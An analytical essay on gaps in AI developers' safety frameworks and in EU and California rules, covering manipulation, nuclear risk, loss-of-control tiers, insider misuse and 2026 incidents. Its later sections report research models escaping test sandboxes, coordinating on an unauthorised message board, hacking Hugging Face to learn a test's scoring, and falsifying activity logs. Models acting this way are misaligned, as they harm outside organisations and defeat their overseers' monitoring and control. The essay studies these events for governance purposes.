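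Hung and colleagues found that thin coverage in federal documents tends to occur where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it. They studied government documents, so the finding does not transfer directly to companies, but it suggests that cumulative and joint harms are a sensible place to look for gaps.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a model, with no human overseeing it, separately attacks the computer systems of 20 hospitals. Each attack kills 40 patients and seriously injures nobody else, so 800 people die. Autonomous cyberattacks are on California's list, but no single incident meets the threshold of harm to more than 50 people. The total is also below the thousands of deaths that count as severe harm in OpenAI's PF. For a developer with a similar voluntary policy and no legal duties outside California, the 800 deaths appear to fall in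 the gap.

But SB 53 covers foreseeable risks as well as harm that has already happened. A developer that can foresee an attack killing 40 patients could hardly rule out one that kills 51, or one that kills 40 and seriously injures 11. It might have to treat the risk as catastrophic from the start, unless something limited the harm, such as the size of the hospitals. The definitions in SB 53 also don't specify when related attacks count as one incident. If the same model attacked all 20 hospitals in one night, the state could argue that the attacks were a single incident.

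The answer is clearer under the Code, which specifies cyber offence without a minimum number of deaths. The hospital attacks would therefore be in C for a signatory that did what the Code requires. Signatories must also report a serious cyberattack involving their model to the AI Office within five days, and a death within ten. Reporting an incident afterwards does not count as coverage, though signatories must take such incidents into account when they next assess the model.

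Existing safeguards might stop the attacks even if no document covers them. Developers usually set thresholds by what a model can do, and a model that can attack 20 hospitals unaided would probably cross one that requires safeguards. That protection would be incidental, so the company could relax it without ever considering the 800 deaths.

In the second case, criminals use a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, twice California's financial threshold, but no single fraud comes close to it. Even without the single-incident rule, the fraud would fall outside SB 53's definition, because the criminals direct the model and the law lists theft only where a model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the model ran the whole scheme by itself, this kind of harm would qualify, and the dispute would be over whether a million frauds are one incident.

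The PF would not cover the fraud on financial grounds, because $2 billion is at most 1 per cent of "hundreds of billions". A signatory of the Code would have a harder decision, because the Code's definition of harmful manipulation includes deceiving large populations through personal targeting, which could describe mass fraud. OpenAI's examples of manipulation in the FGF are influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would count fraud as manipulation.

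Even if the frauds fall in the gap between a developer's documents, other rules may govern them. Criminal law, for example, forbids fraud whether or not it involves a model. Hung and colleagues found that 160 of the 684 federal documents mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 62 of them in detail. They also warn that limited coverage in AI-specific documents doesn't prove inadequate governance, since their collection leaves out most laws that apply to everyone.

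### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can compare only the documents a company publishes, such as the FGF, and not the fuller framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks, and of their model reports unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from these summaries.

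California also exempts large developers' summaries of risk from internal use from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not require that report to include the summaries. Developers may also redact the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years.

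For example, the Code requires measurable tiers for each of its four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, but OpenAI's FGF contains none for manipulation. The full framework may contain them, or OpenAI may have fallen short of the Code. The public cannot check which is true, though the AI Office can.

Companies also describe safety work outside both kinds of document. In the RSP, Anthropic says that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns other than catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, another before external deployment, and monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools. A reader who knew only the FGF might conclude that OpenAI had no such checks. The post does not close the gap between the documents, because a company can abandon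 a practice described in a blog post without amending its framework.

These unseen documents and practices make gaps look larger than they are, but an assessor may also underestimate gaps by taking a heading as proof of coverage or using an incomplete list of risks. Gaps may also look smaller than they are because a company ignores what it wrote. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that outside assessment remains limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

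Any finding also needs a date, because the next version of a document could close a gap or open a new one. When OpenAI announced its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, much of the framework dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

A single document can disprove an alleged gap, but proving one requires access to all of them. For a particular risk, the most useful evidence would be:

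- The full framework sent to the AI Office, which should contain the tiers for the risk, the planned mitigations and the division of responsibility.
- The model report, in which the signatory must describe how it identified risks, give its evaluation results and justify its decision to proceed.
- The summaries sent to California, if the risk comes from internal use.
- The company's records of key decisions, which signatories must be able to give the AI Office on request. These could show whether the company considered the risk and rejected it or never considered it.

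Without such access, an outsider can say only that no public document from a given company covered the risk on a given date. The company could often settle the matter by naming the document that covers the risk and the person responsible for it.

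## Risks that are named but not fully assessed

A company can name a risk in its documents without stating what level of it would be unacceptable. The clearest case is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI once tracked, stopped tracking, and then had to list again because of the EU Code of Practice.

### Harmful manipulation

In the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes the old "Critical" threshold for persuasion, which described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action.

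OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, listed three other ways the company would handle persuasion: its Model Spec (a document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The investigations include finding and disrupting influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

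OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. thezvi agrees that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but argues that this does not excuse OpenAI. OpenAI could have kept persuasion under study by making it a Research Category, as it did with nuclear threats in the same revision. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

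A year later, OpenAI listed manipulation in the FGF beside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but it handles manipulation differently at every later step. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation. The other three each have a table of risk tiers, while manipulation has a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI also says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The FGF has no tiers for manipulation, so it doesn't specify a level of persuasive ability that would stop a release.

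The FGF therefore does not assess the risk against a stated level, but it includes the other elements of coverage at least in outline. OpenAI identifies the risk, names monitoring as the main safeguard, and makes two of its companies, one American and one Irish, responsible for complying with the laws behind the framework.

OpenAI's definition is also narrower than the Code's. It refers only to behaviour, and all its examples are campaigns aimed at the public, while the Code's extends to beliefs and to important decision-makers. A model that helped someone deceive a single central banker in a private conversation would fit the Code's wording better than OpenAI's. This would also be harder to catch by monitoring than a campaign, which involves many accounts and repeated messages.

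### Google's tests and Anthropic's documents

Google DeepMind added a capability level for manipulation in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), it applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in particular high-stakes contexts. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps this level. Google normally tests a new frontier model against its capability levels before the first external release, and it sets earlier alert thresholds to warn that a model is getting close. If a model reaches the manipulation level, Google must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally.

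Google's coverage of manipulation is also limited. For CBRN, Google has added a lower level that covers significant but less severe risks, but it has no such level for manipulation. It also calls its manipulation level "exploratory", the same word OpenAI uses, although Google has both a level and a way to test for it.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the research behind those tests. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants made simulated investment decisions, and others chose between dietary supplements. The researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly told to manipulate them, or a model not explicitly told to do so. They measured whether the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour, and how often it tried manipulative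 tactics.

The models used the most manipulative tactics when the researchers told them to, and they were least effective at manipulating people on health topics. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, so a single score for "manipulation" could mislead, and a developer would have to test each setting it worries about. King says these evaluations are the basis for testing Google's models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

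Anthropic leaves deliberate manipulation by Claude's users to the FCF, so whether Anthropic fully covers the risk depends on the FCF's levels and safeguards. The RSP mentions manipulation only in its part on misaligned systems, where Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate users.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

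OpenAI argues in the FGF that many manipulation risks, including influence operations, are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by evaluating models beforehand. There is a reasonable case for this, because a charity and a covert propaganda unit might ask a model for very similar text. The harm depends on who is asking, how many people they reach and whether they are honest about who they are, and testing the model alone reveals none of these.

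The best evidence on how persuasive current models are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

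The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers in most groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion, in points relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's additional shift |
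|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

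The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, with a delay of about 92 seconds, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information, whether or not it was true.

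In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among those who answered the policy questions, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on new donations.

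Some of this supports OpenAI's position. A persuasive model does little harm if it reaches few people, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to content usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. Fourteen minutes of attention is also hard to get from someone who isn't being paid. An operator could compensate by having many conversations with each target, but monitoring is well suited to detecting that.

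However, the study also suggests that testing before release can be useful, because it shows that researchers can measure persuasive ability precisely enough to tell models and groups of people apart. A basic version of the test needs no human persuaders. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost roughly £2,800 in participants' pay, not counting surveys and staff. Counting factual claims might provide an even cheaper early warning, although the correlation comes from only 13 experimental conditions and might not hold for future models.

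The experiments also pointed to a possible safeguard, making replies shorter and slower, that monitoring for misuse would probably not have revealed. A company that relied on user complaints to find deceptive persuasion would also miss most of it, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

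OpenAI has a stronger argument on severity. No one has shown how large a shift on an opinion scale would lead to harm as severe as the PF requires. The AI systems in the study mostly used facts to argue, whereas King reserves "harmful manipulation" for exploiting people's emotional and cognitive weaknesses. The effects also faded, which suggests that some of the harm is reversible, although the result of an election held a week after the conversations would stand even if voters later changed their minds.

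The evidence supports monitoring as a main safeguard against manipulation, but not as a substitute for stating the level at which a model needs more safeguards. A developer that tests its models can learn whether a new one is much more persuasive than the last, and therefore how much monitoring it needs. The level for requiring more safeguards is harder to choose, which may justify calling a tier provisional but doesn't justify leaving it out.

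### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The beta PF tracked nuclear and radiological threats along with chemical and biological ones, but the current PF leaves nuclear and radiological threats to research. The FGF groups all four again under "CBRN", but its upper tiers use the PF's thresholds for biology and chemistry. Only the "novel threat vector" in Tier 3 could in principle be nuclear, and the FGF's example of one is a biological agent.

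OpenAI says it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and gives biological tests priority because the potential harm is greater. It also says nobody can fully study nuclear risk outside a classified setting, because the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), specialised equipment and a means of delivery.

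The physical barriers are a good reason to expect less risk from a chatbot, since a model that can explain a process still cannot supply plutonium. Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out a tier. It makes a test hard to write, because the company's staff may not know which answers are dangerous, but a tier only has to describe what a model would enable someone to do. In version 2.1 of its RSP, Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. That threshold included nuclear weapons and revealed no secrets about how to build them. Google still includes nuclear and radiological threats in the CBRN category for which it sets capability levels.

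A company could publish a tier of this kind and ask a government laboratory with the necessary clearances to test the model against it. The laboratory could tell the company whether the model had reached the tier without revealing which answers led to that conclusion.

The published commitments to work with governments are much looser than that. OpenAI promises to keep developing threat models for these risks and to "engage with national security stakeholders" on how to assess them. It does not commit to a particular test, a date or a decision that depends on the result. Google says more generally that it may involve governments where appropriate.

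OpenAI's reasons also apply mainly to nuclear bombs. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its maker needs neither fissile material nor a secret bomb design. It would probably do much less harm, which may be why OpenAI gives it little attention. The FGF promises more research on both kinds of threat but gives no separate explanation for the radiological one.

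OpenAI's main omission is again a stated level, and its mitigation is limited because most of its CBRN safeguards address other weapons. Anthropic's gap is in its voluntary framework, the RSP, which no longer has a threshold for these weapons, and the company's commitments depend on the FCF.

### OpenAI's exploratory tiers for loss of control

The FGF also describes most of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control as exploratory, but here the word means something different. OpenAI has written the tiers and warns that they "may evolve substantially". Each tier combines a model's skill at long tasks with its ability to hide what it is doing:

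- Tier 1: the model reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, though not as well as an expert. It behaves deceptively only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to do so.
- Tier 2: the model has about as much impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks. It can also reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers).
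- Tier 3: the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether it is evading human control, or rule this out.

All four elements of coverage are present, but the level is provisional. Each tier combines two abilities, and the FGF does not explain how OpenAI would classify a model that met only half of Tier 2 because it hid its actions very well but worked less competently than an expert.

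The higher tiers are also hard to test, because a model that can evade evaluations may look safe when evaluated. OpenAI partly addresses this with a rule that applies to every category. It says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If OpenAI applied that rule strictly here, a failure to detect deception would not be enough to place a model in a low tier.

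OpenAI exempts "risks related to AI self-improvement" from the exploratory label, but none of the three tiers mentions self-improvement. OpenAI is probably referring to the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for that risk, which are more settled. It has promised to publish any material change to the tiers, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders should be able to see whether a change loosens the tiers.

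Google has a lower-level threshold for stealth (a model's ability to hide its actions) and situational awareness (its ability to understand its own circumstances). Google can still accept the risk from a model that reaches this threshold if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful propensities that would make those abilities dangerous. Judging a model's propensities may be harder than measuring its abilities, particularly if the model is good at concealment.

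### Misuse by a developer's own staff or leaders

Most safeguards against misuse are designed to stop dangerous customers. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its answers and bans accounts. None of this reliably stops an employee who can use a version without those restrictions, or an executive who can order staff to remove them.

The worst outcome would be for a small group to use AI to seize political or military power. Past attempts to seize power have depended on many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse to cooperate or warn the public. If AI systems could do enough of these people's work and obeyed whoever controlled them, this check would weaken. A developer's leaders might be unusually well placed to exploit this, because they could have the most capable systems before anyone else and influence how those systems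 behave.

Power could also concentrate in less dramatic ways. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a political contest depend on AI persuaders, the companies that build them could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This could happen even if everyone had equal access to the models. They add that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, so the overall effect on who holds power is uncertain.

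The risk that an executive at an AI company could use its systems to take over a country should be addressed before it becomes urgent. The danger grows as AI becomes able to do more work without human help, and the people who would have to be restrained are among those who approve the safety policies. Such a takeover is already illegal, and it is reasonable to doubt that one executive could manage it with today's systems, since institutions outside the company would also have to fail.

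Anthropic discusses insiders most directly in the RSP's section on automated research and development. Once AI systems reach the threshold in that section, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that AI would not make it much easier for malicious insiders, even those with the highest level of access, to cause a catastrophe. The argument must account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and for people who modify models without permission. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls on all staff, "up to and including the company's CEO".

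That passage is in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. In both version 3.1 and the current version, Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to those recommendations. It gives the same competitive reason it gave when it dropped its commitment to pause.

Anthropic also makes two narrower promises. First, it plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders, and training that conflicts with the constitution it publishes for its models. The search for such training could reveal an attempt to build hidden loyalties into a model. Second, it will use its industry recommendations as a guide for itself if it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it will require a strong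 argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic identifies the risk and states when stronger measures should begin, but it has not unconditionally committed to adequate mitigation. Responsibility is also difficult to assign when the threat includes the company's leaders. Under version 3.1 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of it afterwards. Since late April, the trust has also been able to request an external review. If an employee reports a breach of the policy by the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive the report. The policy has no equivalent requirement for reports about the chief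 executive, though the board receives quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches.

Wide access to information inside the company is another check, because a secret plan is harder to carry out when many people can see the evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic slightly reduced this access. It had promised to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company. Both concerns are legitimate, but they conflict, because tighter secrecy protects against a disloyal employee but also makes it easier for disloyal leaders to hide something.

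In the FGF, OpenAI treats insiders as a security problem. It screens and trains its personnel, monitors for unusual activity and requires several people to approve access to the weights of unreleased models. These measures could stop an employee from stealing a model, but they would be less effective against leaders who misused one through official channels. The FGF does not identify misuse by leaders as a risk, so it lacks the first element of coverage, as well as any level or safeguard specific to that misuse.

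Concentration of power could still enter a compliance document through the open-ended part of the EU Code, which suggests it as a candidate for assessment. But METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows how easily it can be left out. The August 2025 draft listed concentration of power among example risks for a developer to review. The November draft keeps the general duty to review risks to society but omits the examples. METR says that neither draft describes an ideal framework, so the examples may have been cut only for length. Even so, a developer that copied the later draft could overlook the risk while still following the text.

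Google's framework defines misuse as "threat actors" using the critical capabilities of deployed or stolen models to cause harm. These actors could include an employee. But when a model reaches a dangerous level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. It does require them for high-risk internal deployment when a model reaches the levels for automated research. An employee who used an internal model to plan a cyberattack would therefore face the company's ordinary security controls, but the framework would not require any safeguards on the model's answers.

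## Risks from models in training, testing and internal use

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it. To find out what unreleased models can do, developers give them tools, long tasks and sometimes a connection to other computers. They may also remove safeguards that a public version would have. A test of hacking ability, for example, would reveal little if the model refused every request to hack.

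The developer also has to choose its precautions before it knows the test result. Treating every new model as dangerous would require strict isolation and constant monitoring, which cost money and slow research. Internal use adds other dangers, since companies may let a model write code or run experiments on the systems they use to build the next model.

### What developers promise before release

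OpenAI applies the FGF mainly to models it has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Yet the same document defines systemic risk to include harm from a model's development, storage and use. OpenAI also says that its risk assessments "may take place" during development, but it does not commit to doing them then.

The FGF's security section is firmer. In it, OpenAI says it runs models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), restricts outgoing connections by default and continuously monitors its environments. The section is mostly about protecting model weights and other company assets, so OpenAI may not have written it with outsiders' safety in mind.

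Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, but a dangerous round of testing could begin and end in the months between two reports. The reports seem better suited to slower risks, such as a model gradually gaining influence over Anthropic's own research.

How far the EU AI Act applies to models not yet on the EU market is debated. On the narrower reading, the Act's duties begin only when a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted by Kodama and Chen, supports this reading because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under this reading, a company could test a dangerous model for months, or use it internally for years, without having to tell the AI Office anything about it.

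On the broader reading, the duties apply throughout the development of any model that a company plans to release in the EU, although regulators cannot enforce them until the release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, describes this view and notes that the Act itself requires adversarial testing. The definition's wording favours the narrower reading, but the broader one fits the duties better, because they can hardly include assessing a model before release if they begin only afterwards. Even the broader reading does not easily cover a model that the company never intends to release.

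SB 53 does not depend on release in this way. Its weakness is that the summaries of internal-use risk that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) need only cover "any assessment" the developer chooses to make. LawAI points out that a company can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing internal use less thoroughly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The models gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

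The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, pieced together a timeline from public reports:

- 9 July: the research model begins trying to leave its test environment.
- 11 to 13 July: the models operate inside Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible.
- 18 to 20 July: OpenAI discovers that its own models carried out the attack.
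- 21 July: OpenAI announces this publicly.

OpenAI therefore did not learn what its models had done until five to seven days after the attack ended. In August it published a 38-page report. The attack exposed credentials for four accounts on four services, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

METR investigated the attack independently and published its findings the same day. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for secret information they could use in the test. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

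OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack primarily as a security issue. It now believes that the models resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks, and calls the attack the most severe activity of this kind it has found.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to describing such events as "rogue" AI or loss of human control. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system whose developer gave it both a task and access. She has a point about responsibility, since OpenAI chose the task, the tools and the safeguards. But nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack a real company, and nobody there knew about the attack for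 several days.

Better monitoring might have prevented the breach. According to OpenAI's August report, as quoted by The Western Journal, the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after the breach, but it reflects poorly on the company. According to Harry Booth, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default.

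If Booth is right, OpenAI may not have followed its own compliance document. The FGF, published less than two months before the attack, says that OpenAI continuously monitors its environments. OpenAI could reply that this sentence concerns security systems in general, or that the FGF did not apply to this research model. If neither reply is correct, OpenAI failed to follow its framework, and SB 53 penalises that failure whether or not anyone was hurt.

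### Other incidents in 2026

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts a similar problem at Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests had been misconfigured and dated back to April. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. The public learned of the problem about three months or more after the earliest of these tests.

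OpenAI's agents had also caused trouble before July. According to LawAI, in May they flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A June breach of an Australian government health portal came to light in September.

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity during training and evaluation. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* says governments and universities ran some of the websites involved. It cites newspaper reports that the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. OpenAI said the models ended up on such sites partly because it often directs research models towards authoritative public information.

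Some of this activity was closer to a nuisance than an attack. OpenAI calls it "agent spam" when models post material on other people's websites, for example by using public wiki pages as shared message boards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that in other cases research agents had sent OpenAI's training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI was removing users' images from hosting sites.

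### Applying the reporting rules to the Hugging Face attack

California and the EU both require developers to report certain incidents. Developers report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES under SB 53 and "serious incidents" to the AI Office under the Code of Practice. The table lists each kind of incident, with the deadlines Kodama and Chen give, and compares it with what is publicly known about the attack.

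| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, model weights, causing death or injury | 15 days | No known injury |
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days | No known harm near the threshold |
| SB 53 | Loss of control causing death or injury | 15 days | No known injury |
| SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | Arguable |
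| Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Probably |
| Code | Death of a person | 10 days | No known death |
| Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Probably not |

SB 53 also requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Nothing published about the attack suggests that it posed such a risk.

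Three of California's four categories apply only after harm has occurred. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but an attack that nearly causes a catastrophe does not count as harm from a catastrophic risk. If a foreign state stole a model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would often have nothing to report under these three categories.

Only the category for deception plausibly applies. According to LawAI, some agents falsified the records of their own activity. SB 53 makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but this test was meant to measure hacking, so the exception probably does not apply. It is harder to decide whether the behaviour showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents had cooperated, without permission, to attack a real company, which suggests that a more damaging attack was possible.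 OpenAI could answer that the damage was limited and that the agents were pursuing a test score. LawAI thinks a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence, and this uncertainty gives a company that would prefer not to report the incident a defensible reason not to.

The reporting duty in California's SB 53 also applies only to incidents involving models above a compute threshold, and LawAI says public data do not confirm whether the research model exceeded it. If it did not, whether the duty applied would depend on what GPT-5.6 Sol had done and how much compute OpenAI had used to train it.

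It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the attack to Cal OES. If OpenAI considered it reportable and discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. Outsiders cannot obtain any report through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

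OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it was not clear that the law required it to. The EU wrote the AI Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems, before it added rules for the models inside them. The only part of the definition that might cover the attack is "serious harm to property", and LawAI says that property there appears to mean physical objects.

The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model" as serious incidents. One of their examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so the phrase apparently covers breaches by a model as well as attacks on one. The Code is clearer, because it covers serious breaches that a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to. Neither text binds the courts, but OpenAI has signed the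 Code and the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

On the narrower reading of the AI Act's reach over unreleased models, the research model could not have triggered the duty to report alone, because it was never meant for the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and it had gone on sale two days before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, which gave the AI Office a better claim to a report. LawAI argues that the report then had to include the research model, because information that left out the main attacker would hardly be relevant. If OpenAI had tested only the research model that week, the duty might not have applied to the same attack at all.

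OpenAI's other reports follow no obvious pattern. According to a post on a training company's blog, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), OpenAI filed one about a dormant German wiki that its agents had filled with messages. The Commission confirmed it was examining the report but did not say when it arrived or which article of the Act it fell under. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, although it involved attempts to steal credentials, and has not said whether it reported the breach in Australia. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty is part of the reason.

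Companies have some incentive to report doubtful cases. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Neither rule clearly requires developers to report near misses. Hennis notes that signatories of the Code must consider near misses when they identify risks and when they decide whether to reassess their frameworks, but its reporting commitment covers only serious incidents. If the research model's first attempts to leave its environment, on 9 July, had failed, they would probably have been a near miss. OpenAI might then have had to consider them when identifying risks, without having to report them to the AI Office.

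### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, before the state's reporting rules had changed. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards and monitoring allowed experimental agents to reach outside systems, including Hugging Face's, according to News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

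LawAI sees a plausible argument that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, also covers these attacks, but courts would first have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. Unlike a human hacker, OpenAI intended to run a test, not to break in. LawAI therefore wants Congress to extend the law explicitly to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

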